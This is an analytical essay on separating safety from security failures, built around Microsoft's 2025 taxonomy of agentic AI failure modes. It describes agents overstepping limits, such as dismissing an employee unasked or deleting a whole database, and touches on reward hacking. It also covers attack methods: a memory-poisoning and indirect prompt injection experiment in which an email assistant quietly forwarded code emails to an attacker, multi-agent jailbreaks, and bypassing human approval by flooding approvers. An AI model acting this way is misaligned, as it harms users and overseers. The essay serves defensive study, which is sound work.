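# Separating safety failures from security failures in taxonomies of agentic AI

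## The 2025 Microsoft taxonomy and its terms

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, and is usually built around a large language model (a model trained to produce text). *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues that Microsoft published on 24 April 2025, describes 27 failure modes of such systems. A failure mode is a particular way of going wrong, as distinct from its cause and the damage that follows. The whitepaper classifies each failure mode as a safety or security failure, and as novel or existing. It separately lists eight effects of these failures, including harm to users and loss of trust.

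### Agents, and how an attacker reaches them

People in the industry still disagree about what counts as an agent. Bryan and colleagues started from a World Economic Forum definition, "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals", and broke it down into five capabilities. They expected most agents to have some or all of them:

- autonomy, making decisions and taking actions without a person directing each one;
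- environment observation, taking in information about the surroundings;
- environment interaction, changing something in those surroundings;
- memory, keeping information about the user, the task or the context for later use;
- collaboration, working with other agents.

For example, an assistant that manages someone's email watches the inbox, decides whether a message needs an answer, sends one if it does, and stores facts about its user's projects for next time. If it hands meeting requests to a separate scheduling agent, it also collaborates. A plain chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, does very little of this.

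The same assistant has a weakness that comes with language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many of the security holes in applications of these models to this shared channel. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the model receives the request and the page as one text. An attacker who controls the page can write instructions into it, and the model may follow them as if the user had typed them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the user is the victim, whereas in direct prompt injection the user is the attacker. Microsoft (2025) noted that white text on a white background can hide the instructions from the user, and that an email, a shared document or the output of a software tool can also carry them. The attacker can obtain private data or run commands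 with the user's permissions. Bryan and colleagues use Microsoft's abbreviation for indirect injection, XPIA, and thought it potentially the most significant failure mode, because it threatens any agent that reads outside material and can lead to other failures.

The whitepaper includes an experiment on such an email assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write to and search its own long-term memory. The team sent it one email with an instruction to forward messages about the company's code to an outside address, and the assistant stored the instruction. Thirty test emails followed, ten of which concerned internal code and called for a reply. The assistant forwarded four of those ten to the outside address and answered the other six without searching its memory. When the team changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to search its memory before every reply,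 the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The percentages are rough because the test used only ten emails and one model. Still, the change that doubled the attack's success is one a developer might well make to improve the product. The attack was also hard to notice. In early versions, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply. After the team reworded the malicious email to ask for a "quiet" forward, the assistant answered the sender normally and sent the attacker a separate copy. It still handled unrelated emails correctly.

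### How Microsoft made the taxonomy

Microsoft's AI Red Team produced the taxonomy. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. The team had listed AI failures before. Microsoft's announcement of the whitepaper mentions a 2019 catalogue of failures in traditional AI systems and a 2020 matrix of attacks that the company drew up with the US non-profit MITRE and 11 other organisations. For agents, the team used failure mode and effects analysis, a reliability engineering method in which analysts work through a system and ask how it could fail and what would follow.

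The material came partly from the team's own attacks on Microsoft's agents and partly from reviews of code and of threat models, which analyse who might attack a system and how. Groups from across the company then vetted and refined the list, including Microsoft Research, several teams that build agents, the Microsoft Security Response Center, to which outside researchers report vulnerabilities, and the Office of Responsible AI, named for Microsoft's programme on fairness, transparency, accountability and related aims. People who deal with security holes and people who deal with unfair or harmful products therefore worked on the same list, which helps explain why it needed two columns.

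The team also interviewed practitioners outside Microsoft who were building agents and agent frameworks. Microsoft's whitepaper describes these interviews as the first step, meant to find out what agents look like now and may look like later, but the company's announcement describes them as the last step, meant to refine an existing list. Neither account gives the number of interviews or of systems tested.

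Apart from the email experiment, the taxonomy gives readers little evidence to inspect. Each entry has a short description and one or two hypothetical scenarios, and the analysis covered both existing systems and ones the team expected in the future. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which announced seven more entries, described the first edition as "largely forward-looking". The 27 entries are informed predictions backed by some testing, not a count of past failures.

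### The four definitions

Bryan and colleagues write that security failures "result in loss of confidentiality, availability, or integrity of the agentic AI system". Their example is a failure that allows a threat actor (their term for an attacker) to alter the system's intent.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three classic properties that computer security tries to protect. NIST defines *confidentiality* as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", meaning that only the right people can read something. Its main definition of *integrity* is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", meaning that only the right people can change it, and only in proper ways. It defines *availability* as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". The email assistant lost integrity when the attacker's instruction entered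 its memory, and confidentiality when it forwarded the first message. If the attacker had told it to refuse every request, its user would have lost availability.

The NIST glossary collects several definitions of integrity, which differ on whether an attacker must be involved. One, from an old US Defense Department standard, covers "accidental or malicious alteration", so data can lose its integrity through a mistake. Another defines it in terms of an attacker's ability to manipulate data. Microsoft's definition concerns the integrity of the whole system, which is broader than the integrity of its data. In its own classification of attacks on generative AI, NIST similarly counted it as an integrity violation when an attacker forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives". An agent can fail in that sense even if all its files are intact.

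Bryan and colleagues define safety failures as those that "affect the responsible implementation of AI", "typically resulting in harm to the users ...". Their example is a system whose bias gives one group of users worse service. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook, informs the scope of "responsible", so "safety" covers much more than physical danger. Microsoft's announcement uses "often" where the whitepaper uses "typically", but under either wording a failure can count as a safety failure without harming anyone.

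The taxonomy also divides failure modes into novel and existing ones. A failure mode is novel if it is "unique to agentic AI" and nobody has yet observed it in "non-agentic generative AI systems". The standard example is a failure in the messages that agents send one another, since a lone chatbot has no such messages. Existing failure modes are "observable in other AI systems" but "gain in importance in agentic AI systems due to their increased risk". In the announcement, increased risk means a larger impact or a higher likelihood.

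### The 27 entries

Crossing the two divisions gives four groups. The names below are the whitepaper's own, in alphabetical order within each group.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios; Intra-agent Responsible AI (RAI) issues; Organizational knowledge loss; Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Agent compromise; Agent flow manipulation; Agent impersonation; Agent injection; Agent provisioning poisoning; Multi-agent jailbreaks |
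| **Existing** | Bias amplification; Hallucinations; Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent; Insufficient transparency and accountability; Misinterpretation of instructions; Parasocial relationships; User impersonation | Excessive agency; Function compromise and malicious functions; Human-in-the-loop bypass; Incorrect permissions; Insufficient isolation; Loss of data provenance; Memory poisoning and theft; Resource exhaustion; Targeted knowledge base poisoning; XPIA |

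All six novel security entries involve an attacker and a system of several agents. In agent compromise, the attacker takes over an existing agent by giving it new instructions or a different model. In agent injection, the attacker adds a malicious agent to the system; Bryan and colleagues imagine ten extra agents that all vote the same way in a system that decides by consensus. In agent impersonation, the added agent passes for an existing one, for instance by taking its name. Agent provisioning poisoning corrupts the process that creates new agents, so that they are malicious from the start. Agent flow manipulation changes the order of the work or cuts it short, as when a crafted prompt makes one agent end its output with the word STOP, which causes the framework to stop. In a multi-agent jailbreak, the agents together assemble text that makes a model drop its guardrails, so that a filter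 that looks for known jailbreaks doesn't detect it.

The novel safety failures can occur without an attacker. Intra-agent RAI issues arise when agents exchange harmful language and a user sees it in the logs. Harms of allocation occur when an agent serves some people better than others. For example, a scheduling agent with no rule for setting priorities favours staff in the United States and gives colleagues elsewhere less convenient hours. Organizational knowledge loss happens when a company hands over a task, such as its bookkeeping, to agents and forgets how to do it. The last entry, on prioritization, covers agents that put their objective before the safety of people or other systems. In one scenario, a laboratory agent makes a harmful compound while people are in the room.

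Among the existing security entries, memory poisoning is the attack used in the email experiment. Its name in the table includes "and theft", but theft isn't covered in the detailed description. Targeted knowledge base poisoning corrupts an agent's reference documents instead of its memory. For example, an employee might add praise for himself to the file an agent uses to write his performance review. XPIA is indirect prompt injection. In human-in-the-loop bypass, an attacker gets around a required human approval by exploiting a flaw in the logic or by flooding the person with requests until they approve without reading. Function compromise, listed as "tool compromise" in the detailed pages, is tampering with a tool that the agent uses. With incorrect permissions, the agent has more access than its user, and an attacker exploits the extra access. Resource exhaustion means making the agent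 waste so much computing power that others lose the service.

The remaining three security entries describe weak design at least as much as attacks. Insufficient isolation lets an agent's actions, such as running code, affect systems outside its intended scope. Excessive agency means that nobody has set proper limits on what the agent may do. For example, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. Loss of data provenance occurs when data loses its labels as it passes between agents, so that a later control fails to recognise a classified document.

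The existing safety entries are the most varied group. Insufficient transparency and accountability means that no record shows how an agent reached a decision. Parasocial relationships are damaging attachments that users form to agents. Bias amplification is the spread of prejudice from a user to an agent's memory and back, or from one agent to another. User impersonation occurs when an agent passes for a human without disclosing what it is. Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent occurs when an agent asks for approval but explains too little. Hallucinations are false statements presented as fact. Misinterpretation of instructions occurs when an agent misunderstands a request, for example by deleting a whole table when a user says "get rid of it" about one record.

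Security has 16 of the 27 entries, and Microsoft's authors also gave it most of their early attention. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (Lemos, 2025) reports that Pete Bryan singled out four security entries as the more immediate problems, namely agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, human-in-the-loop bypass and memory poisoning. But Bryan leads security research for the red team, whose job is to find out what attackers can do, so the emphasis on security may partly reflect the team's role.

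### Stated limits and open questions

Microsoft called the taxonomy a first iteration. Bryan and colleagues did not present the list as exhaustive or expect every entry to apply to every agent. They also left out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless agents make those failures worse. They included hallucination because an agent can act on its own error. In their scenario, a laboratory agent invents a melting point that is too high, heats the material to that temperature and damages the equipment.

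The taxonomy lists each failure under either safety or security, although its definitions allow a failure to belong to both. Insufficient intelligibility is under safety, yet its scenario ends with a loss of confidentiality, when a sensitive document reaches people who should not have it. Excessive agency is under security, even though no attacker is involved in the employee's dismissal. It is unclear whether the deciding factor is the property the system loses, the person who suffers, or the presence of someone who meant the failure to happen. Loss of user trust is in neither column because the taxonomy classes it as an effect, although it can follow from failures in both. Bias is under safety, but an attacker could plant it. It is also unclear how firm the line between novel and existing failures can be, since unequal treatment of users counts as novel and bias amplification does not. A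 company that adopts the table still has to decide which of its teams will deal with a failure that fits both columns.

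## Three tests that separate safety from security

Engineers use at least three tests to tell safety failures from security failures. Under the attacker test, a failure is a security failure if someone caused it on purpose and a safety failure if nobody did. Under the property test, it is a security failure if the system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under the harm test, it is a security failure if it harms the system and a safety failure if it harms people or things outside it. The three tests often agree, but they conflict when an accident exposes private data or an attack injures a bystander.

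### The attacker test

According to Mühlberg (2022), in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT*, the fundamental distinction between safety and security is whether a malicious adversary is present. On this account, safety engineers control recognised hazards, mostly environmental conditions and human error, which they expect to stay within certain limits. An adversary looks for ways to act outside those limits, so a design can cope with every fault its makers expected and still fail under attack.

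*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes the same division for AI and illustrates it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number she computes from the message *m* with a public formula, CRC(*m*). Bob applies the formula to the message he receives, and if his result differs from the checksum, he knows something has changed. This works against noise but not against Eve, who wants to deceive Bob and can write a new message *m′*, compute CRC(*m′*) herself and send both. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*). Eve can't produce a code that matches *m′* because the code depends on a secret key *k* that only Alice and Bob have.

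The example shows why an attacker changes an engineer's work. It is less helpful for telling the two failures apart by their results, because the message loses its integrity either way, and under the property test both would count as security failures. Lin and colleagues avoid this conflict by including the attacker in their definition. They define AI security as an AI system's resilience "against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", which preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes. Under these definitions, a harmful leak that nobody intended is a safety failure, even though the system lost its confidentiality.

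However, intent can be hard to establish. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes a grey area in which ordinary users provoke an AI system out of curiosity or for fun. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations with users.

### The property test and the harm test

The property test comes from computer security. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, cite a 2004 paper by Avizienis and colleagues, who define security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity, and availability. This definition doesn't require malice. If a bug shows one patient's records to another, the system has lost confidentiality even though nobody attacked it.

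The harm test usually concerns the direction of the harm. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for separate Chinese terms, adopts Bloomfield and Rushby's formulation, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. Qi and colleagues describe the aims of the two fields in much the same way, treating a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian as a safety problem and poisoned training data as a security problem.

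An older test separates safety from security by the degree of harm. Burns, McDermid and Dobson, whose 1992 definitions Gleirscher and Kugele quote, call a service safety-critical if its behaviour could cause "absolute harm" to resources for which its operator is responsible. They call it security-critical if it could cause "relative harm" but never absolute harm. The two categories therefore cannot overlap, because a service that could cause both kinds of harm is only safety-critical.

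Paul (2016) explains in *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering* that the 1992 paper also distinguishes the two by how the harm comes about. In a safety-critical system, a computer failure combined with the standing conditions around it is enough to harm something important. In a security-critical system, the failure only creates a vulnerability, and the harm follows when someone exploits it. So even this early definition by harm relied partly on the attacker test.

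### Where the tests disagree

Gleirscher and Kugele suggest that safety and security share one principle, "the protection of an asset from an undesired event caused by an agent". In security, the asset is information, the event is unauthorised access or influence, and the agent is an attacker. In safety, the asset is a person, an animal or the environment, the event is injury or damage, and the agent is the system itself.

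This principle also explains why the tests can disagree. The attacker test depends on the agent, the property test on the event and the harm test on the asset, and real failures can combine elements typical of safety with elements typical of security. When a hacker takes over a car and runs someone down, the hacker is an agent typical of security, while the person hit is an asset typical of safety. The table applies the tests to six simple cases.

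| Case | Attacker test | Property test | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased medical system gives some patients worse advice | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A competitor copies a secret model by sending it many queries | Security | Security | Security |
| A hacker takes over a self-driving car and hits a pedestrian | Security | Security | Safety |
| A bug shows one patient's records to another | Safety | Security | Safety |
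| A disk fault corrupts an assistant's memory, and staff restore it before anyone uses it | Safety | Security | Security |
| A criminal asks an unmodified model to write a scam letter, and it does | Security | Safety | Safety |

Any two of the tests give different answers in at least two cases. Some of the answers also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. The copied model counts as damage to the system only if the system includes the owner's secrets. The scam letter is contentious too. As Lin and colleagues point out, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety, although malicious use centres on a person with bad intentions.

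Other industries had this problem before AI did. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed existing definitions of "safety" and "security" and found that the meanings of both words vary considerably by context. Their framework, whose name stands for "System vs. Environment & Malicious vs. Accidental", combines two distinctions that correspond closely to the harm test and the attacker test. It has no separate place for the property test. When they mapped the definitions used in power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications onto the framework, they found inconsistencies and overlaps. Later work, which Paul summarises, replaced the two words with six narrower ones: defence, safeguards, self-protection, robustness, containment ability and reliability. "Robustness" and "defence" give an engineer more information than "safety" and "security"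 do, but everyone involved has to learn a new vocabulary.

AI researchers disagree in a similar way. Qi and colleagues cite an influential 2016 paper that focuses on accidents and treats security as a neighbouring field, a 2021 paper that counts many security problems as part of AI safety, and a security writer who considers safety part of security. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excludes research on protecting them against adversaries. A rule about "AI safety" could therefore leave out attacks if its authors and readers understood the term differently.

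Qi and colleagues propose asking separately what engineers want to protect and which threats they assume. This helps with a dispute about jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its guardrails. Critics say that the bomb-making instructions people obtain this way are too naive to be dangerous, so the attacks hardly matter. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is itself a property worth protecting, and that breaking it is a security failure even if nobody gets hurt. Both can be right about the same jailbreak, because the critics apply the harm test and look for victims outside the system, while Qi and colleagues apply the property test. The case for studying the jailbreak then rests on Qi and colleagues' prediction that the same weakness will do more damage in more capable models.

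### How Microsoft changed its test

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), published jointly by Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, uses the attacker test to divide 17 failures into two groups. Eleven are intentional, meaning an active adversary is trying to subvert the system. The other six are unintentional, meaning the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". These six include reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want, and incomplete testing, such as not checking how a car behaves after the wind has knocked down a stop sign.

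The 2019 taxonomy also records what each failure compromises. For every attack, it lists one or more of the classic security properties: integrity for seven, confidentiality for six and availability for two. For every unintentional failure, it lists "Safety of the system". Siva Kumar and colleagues applied the property test only to failures they had already classed as attacks using the attacker test, so the two tests couldn't give different results here.

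Intent is the only important difference between two of the taxonomy's entries, perturbation attacks and "common corruption". In both, a disturbed image leads to a wrong answer. In a perturbation attack, someone adds noise to an X-ray image so that the system reads a normal scan as abnormal, and the taxonomy records a loss of integrity. In common corruption, fog, noise or a change in brightness makes an image recognition system perform much worse, and the taxonomy records a loss of safety.

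The perturbation attack also doesn't fit the taxonomy's own definition of integrity, under which only authorised parties can modify the system, because the attacker modifies the image and not the system. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that seven of their 11 attacks don't violate the traditional idea of unauthorised access, since the attacker submits a query just as a legitimate user would. Such an attack counts as a loss of integrity only if integrity means that the system does its job properly. But fog can also stop a system from doing its job, so on that reading the property test would turn many ordinary errors into security failures. Qi and colleagues exclude these errors by requiring that the system be free from "unauthorized manipulation", which in effect makes the test depend on an attacker again.

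The 2019 division also has a doubtful case. It lists Tay as an example of a poisoning attack, in which attackers contaminate the data a system learns from. Every user who taught Tay to misbehave therefore counts as an attacker, including any who were only amusing themselves.

The 2025 edition defines its categories by consequence. Bryan and colleagues mention an attacker in their example of a security failure but not in the definition. They also describe agent misalignment, an effect in which an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator doesn't want. It can arise "benignly" from problems in data or models, or from a deliberate attack, which would have been two different failures in 2019.

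The 2025 definition of security uses the property test, while the definition of safety is closer to the harm test, so the hijacked car satisfies both definitions. Under the attacker test, a failure can't count as both, at least if investigators can agree on whether there was an attacker.

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents the taxonomy as a continuation of the 2019 work and doesn't mention the change. The change was probably deliberate, because Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the first author in 2019, also co-wrote the 2025 whitepaper. The new method may have contributed, since failure mode and effects analysis starts from a failure and traces its consequences. Defining failures by consequence can also make them quicker to classify. A company that finds a confidential file on a public website knows at once that it has lost confidentiality,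 but it may need weeks to find out whether anyone exposed the file on purpose.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The best argument that the division is principled is that the risk of accidents is easier to measure than the risk of attacks. Qi and colleagues observe that accidental failures tend to be stable once engineers have identified them. With enough data, engineers can estimate how often each kind occurs, although a rare event may still surprise them. Attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point, so past frequencies are a poor predictor of what they will do next.

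The two measures look like this, where *L*(*x*) is the loss when the system receives the input *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of that input in ordinary use:

> average loss = Σ *p*(*x*) · *L*(*x*), over all inputs that occur in ordinary use
>
> worst-case loss = max *L*(*x*), over all inputs that an attacker can supply

Developers try to minimize the average loss to reduce accidents and the maximum loss to resist attacks. The second is a minimax problem. The maximum doesn't depend on the probability *p*(*x*), so an input that almost never occurs by chance can determine it, even though that input adds almost nothing to the average.

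Suppose one input in a million triggers a fault, and each failure causes a loss of one unit. The average loss is then 0.000001 units per run, and the worst-case loss is one unit per run. Over ten million independent runs without an attacker, the operator should expect about ten failures. The actual number will be between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, so the operator can plan for it, for instance by setting aside money for compensation.

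Now suppose an attacker knows an input that triggers the fault and can supply it in some runs. The table gives the expected number of failures. In the last column, the developer has added a filter that stops nine in ten triggering inputs, and the attacker has found one that gets through.

| Runs the attacker controls | Expected failures, no filter | Expected failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|
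| None | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,001 |
| All ten million | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

An attacker who controls only ten of the ten million runs doubles the number of failures. The filter improves safety by cutting accidents by 90%, but it hardly helps against someone who can cause a thousand failures. Qi and colleagues argue that the guardrails of language models should be judged this way. The guardrails reduce accidental harm, though some people conclude that they are useless because jailbreaks get past them easily. Security researchers apply a stricter standard, under which a single successful attack can largely discredit a defence.

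The attacker first has to find the input. Random guessing would take a million attempts on average, which an automated search might well manage. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter on engineering standards, describes how the risk from a flaw changes as people discover it and learn to exploit it. While nobody knows about the flaw, or people know about it but can't trigger it, harm occurs only as often as it would by accident. Once a working exploit exists, harm is far more likely, and how likely depends on whether anyone has the access and the motive to use it. The chapter gives the example of a device that cuts off the electricity when current leaks from a circuit. The safety analysis assumes, based on experience, that the device will malfunction once a year. An intruder who gets in through a smart meter could reprogram it to malfunction, and do so again the day after someone resets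 or replaces it, so the fault could occur daily instead of yearly.

The same chapter rejects probability altogether as a measure of security risk, because nobody can calculate the probability that a person with the right skills will quarrel at home and decide to do some damage. It proposes rating a vulnerability by how few obstacles remain before someone can use it and how severe the harm would be. Not all engineers agree. Paul describes a method from 2009 that combines fault trees, which trace how accidents happen, with attack trees, which trace how attacks happen, and calculates with both. The method requires probabilities for attacks as well as accidents, and the chapter considers attack probabilities unobtainable, so the method doesn't settle the dispute.

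The contrast between average and worst case is also limited because safety engineers consider worst cases too. According to *The Notion of Security Risk*, they commonly assume the worst harm that a hazard could cause, since the full range of outcomes is hard to estimate. They still combine that harm with a likelihood. The firmer difference is that engineers can estimate how often an accident will happen, whereas an attack depends on somebody's choice.

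This argument favours the attacker test. In the worked example, adding an attacker can leave the fault, the property lost and the people harmed unchanged, but it enormously changes the expected number of failures. Microsoft's 2019 division reflected this difference directly. The 2025 definitions reflect it only indirectly, to the extent that losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability usually come from attacks.

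### Harms that cross the division

One objection is that the harms still overlap, however one measures the risks. Qi and colleagues describe a chain in which an adversary compromises a system, the system behaves abnormally, and its users suffer. This begins as a security failure and ends as a safety failure, so security is often a precondition of safety. Lin and colleagues add that safety problems can also create security problems, since an attacker can exploit a predictable bias to spread disinformation. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* points out that even a safety mechanism can give attackers something new to attack.

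In *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) concluded that treating safety and security as separate disciplines was "increasingly becoming untenable". The subtitle is a good rule for a machine that can injure people, because a safety analysis means little if a stranger can switch off the protections it relies on. It is less convincing as a general rule. Paul cites a 2009 study of industrial safety devices which found that a hacker would most likely force the system into its safe state, stopping the plant without hurting anyone.

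The overlap is therefore a good reason for safety and security specialists to work together, but a weaker one for merging their methods. Similarly, a 1999 study of requirements for an air traffic control system, also in Paul's review, warned that a single unified method could involve compromises that left some risks unnoticed. It preferred two sets of requirements that engineers would check against each other. For the one-in-a-million fault, engineers would describe the fault once, then separately assess how often it will happen by accident and how easily someone could trigger it.

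## Whether the 27 failure modes fit the definitions

The table below applies the attacker, property and harm tests to the descriptions and scenarios that Bryan and colleagues wrote for the 27 entries, to check whether the labels follow from the definitions. Microsoft didn't publish such a sorting. This one is an interpretation, and another reader might judge several entries differently.

An entry has a "yes" under "Attacker" if its description or scenario includes someone who deliberately makes the system go wrong. The next column lists the security properties lost, on the important assumption that the data an agent handles is part of the system. The last column lists who or what is harmed outside the system.

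| Entry | Microsoft's label | Attacker | Property lost | Harmed outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Security | Yes | Integrity, availability | Users whom the agent refuses |
| Agent injection | Security | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality | Owners of exposed data |
| Agent impersonation | Security | Yes | Integrity | Nobody mentioned |
| Agent flow manipulation | Security | Yes | Integrity | Nobody mentioned |
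| Agent provisioning poisoning | Security | Yes | Integrity | Nobody mentioned |
| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Security | Yes | Integrity | Nobody mentioned |
| Memory poisoning | Security | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality | User whose email leaks |
| Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Security | Yes | Integrity | Employer misled by a review |
| XPIA | Security | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality | Owners of leaked documents |
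| Human-in-the-loop bypass | Security | Yes | Integrity | Nobody mentioned |
| Function compromise | Security | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality | Owners of leaked documents |
| Incorrect permissions | Security | Yes | Confidentiality | Staff whose records leak |
| Resource exhaustion | Security | Yes | Availability | Other users |
| Insufficient isolation | Security | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality | Owner of a database |
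| Excessive agency | Security | No | Doubtful | Dismissed employee |
| Loss of data provenance | Security | No | Confidentiality | Owners of classified data |
| Intra-agent RAI issues | Safety | No | None | User who reads the logs |
| Harms of allocation | Safety | No | None | Staff outside the United States |
| Organizational knowledge loss | Safety | No | Doubtful | The organisation |
| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Safety | No | Integrity, availability | Database users, laboratory staff |
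| Insufficient transparency and accountability | Safety | No | None | Employees in a pay dispute |
| Parasocial relationships | Safety | No | None | The user |
| Bias amplification | Safety | No | None | The user |
| User impersonation | Safety | No | None | A new employee |
| Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | Safety | No | Confidentiality | Owner of a leaked document |
| Hallucinations | Safety | No | None | Laboratory equipment |
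| Misinterpretation of instructions | Safety | No | Integrity, availability | Database users |

An attacker appears in 14 of the 16 security entries and in none of the 11 safety entries. Of those 14, nine mention a threat actor in their descriptions, and three more mention malicious agents or a malicious element. The descriptions of the other two, multi-agent jailbreaks and insufficient isolation, mention neither, but their scenarios include an attacker. Among the safety entries, user impersonation comes closest to involving an attacker. Its description warns that malicious abuse could lead to attacks such as phishing, but in its scenario an employer openly sets up agents to stand in for its staff, and a newcomer mistakes one for a colleague.

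Sorting the entries by the attacker test alone would therefore reproduce Microsoft's table except for excessive agency and loss of data provenance. The published definition of security fits less well. Fifteen security entries clearly involve the loss of a security property, but so do three safety entries. The property test matches Microsoft's label for 23 of the 27 entries, or for 22 to 24 depending on how two doubtful cases are classified. One doubtful case is organizational knowledge loss, where the scenario is that a company loses access to its bookkeeping agent because the supplier goes out of business. Losing the agent is a loss of availability, but the failure Microsoft describes is that nobody at the company remembers how to keep the books.

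The harm test hardly separates the safety and security columns. It would put 22 of the 27 entries under safety, because most of the attacks also hurt someone outside the system. Bryan and colleagues list "user harm" as a possible effect of all six novel security failures, but of only three of the four novel safety failures.

The attacker test leads the property test by only a few entries, and that lead partly reflects the examples the red team chose. Several of the 14 failures could also happen by accident. With XPIA, for example, an agent might obey a maintenance manual that tells its reader to restart the server, without anyone intending it. The entry on incorrect permissions warns of "inadvertent data exposure". If the team had written accidental scenarios for these entries, the attacker count would be lower, although the weaknesses would be the same.

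### Entries that fit the other column

The scenarios in three safety entries involve lost or leaked data. In the prioritization entry, an agent assigned to add entries to a database runs low on storage and deletes all the existing entries to make room. In the misinterpretation entry, the agent takes "get rid of it" to mean deleting the whole table. In the third, an agent asks for permission to send an email without mentioning its recipients or content, and the user approves it, unaware that it will leak data.

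All three look like security failures under the standard US definitions. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) rates the importance of confidentiality by how much an "unauthorized disclosure of information" could harm an organisation or individuals, and the leak was such a disclosure. Both deletions were losses of availability, because users could no longer access their data.

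In the extracts from the same standard in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, integrity also includes "non-repudiation and authenticity". Non-repudiation means people can't credibly deny what they did, and authenticity means something comes from where it seems to. On a generous reading, integrity could then cover two more safety entries, the agent that keeps no record of how it allocated staff rewards and the agent that passes for a human, and the property test would fit Microsoft's table even less well.

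Security practice also covers accidents. West Virginia University's *Taxonomy of Threat Sources* lists mistakes by users and administrators alongside hostile individuals, groups and states. ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline for assessing risks to the internet's domain name system, allows for a broad assessment of "all sources, adversarial and non-adversarial". A security team that followed either document would probably expect people to report an accidentally deleted table.

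Excessive agency has the reverse problem. When the agent uses its access to the HR system to dismiss an employee without being asked, no secret leaks and no service stops, so the only property the system could have lost is integrity. The dismissal could count as a loss of integrity because the agent improperly changed the employee's record, or because it stopped doing what its owners intended. But much the same is true of the agent that emptied the database, which also had a legitimate task and the necessary access, and took a drastic step that nobody had requested. It is hard to define integrity so that the dismissal is a security failure and the emptied database isn't.

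Microsoft may have classed excessive agency as a security failure because the remedy, limiting what software may do, is ordinary work for a security engineer. Loss of data provenance, the other security failure that involves no attacker, also concerns control over access. But limiting permissions would also have prevented the database agent from deleting entries.

Microsoft could reply that its definition covers only the confidentiality, integrity and availability "of the agentic AI system", and that a database the agent manages is a separate system, so deleting the database leaves the agent intact. The whitepaper's wording partly supports this. The entry on prioritization describes agents that put their objective before the safety of users "or other systems", and elsewhere Bryan and colleagues describe a computer as part of an agent's environment.

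This reply justifies the safety label for both deletions, but it also moves excessive agency to safety, because the HR system is separate from the agent too. It matters less for the attacks that reach outside data. In the scenario for insufficient isolation, for example, the attacker gets the agent to write malicious code, so the agentic system loses its own integrity before any data leaves the database.

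The reply also doesn't separate the vague approval request from loss of data provenance. In both scenarios, an agentic system has legitimate access to restricted material and passes it to someone who shouldn't see it. Both have a safeguard that fails because information is missing. The output filter doesn't have the data's classification, and the user can't see who the recipients are. Microsoft classifies the first as a security failure and the second as a safety failure, although neither involves an attacker and both breach the system's confidentiality.

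### Two pairs of similar failures

In both memory poisoning and bias amplification, the agent stores something it was told, and the stored text changes what it does later. The text is an attacker's order in the poisoning scenario and a user's persistent misogynistic remarks in the bias scenario, which the agent eventually repeats to him.

The property test can separate these two only if we ask who was entitled to influence the memory. A user is entitled to share his opinions with his own assistant, but a stranger has no right to give it orders. The distinction is less clear when a team shares the assistant, because one member's opinions then affect how it treats the others.

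The attacker test separates them easily, and the difference affects how well a remedy works. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside authentication or validation before an agent stores anything in memory. If the user does the checking, this should work fairly well against an attacker, because the user doesn't want the attacker's instruction. It would do little about the misogyny, because the user would be approving his own remarks.

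The other pair concerns human approval. A person may approve an action without understanding it because an attacker wore them down with requests, or because an agent made a single vague request. The attacker test again matches Microsoft's labels, security for the first and safety for the second, but this time the remedies are largely the same.

Microsoft reported in 2026 that human-in-the-loop bypass was the weakness its red team had exploited most consistently over the previous year. It recommended breaking combined actions into separate steps before asking for approval, and writing the approval request from the underlying tool call instead of the agent's description. Microsoft intended these measures to stop attacks, but in the accidental case, a request written from the tool call would also have shown the user where the document was going.

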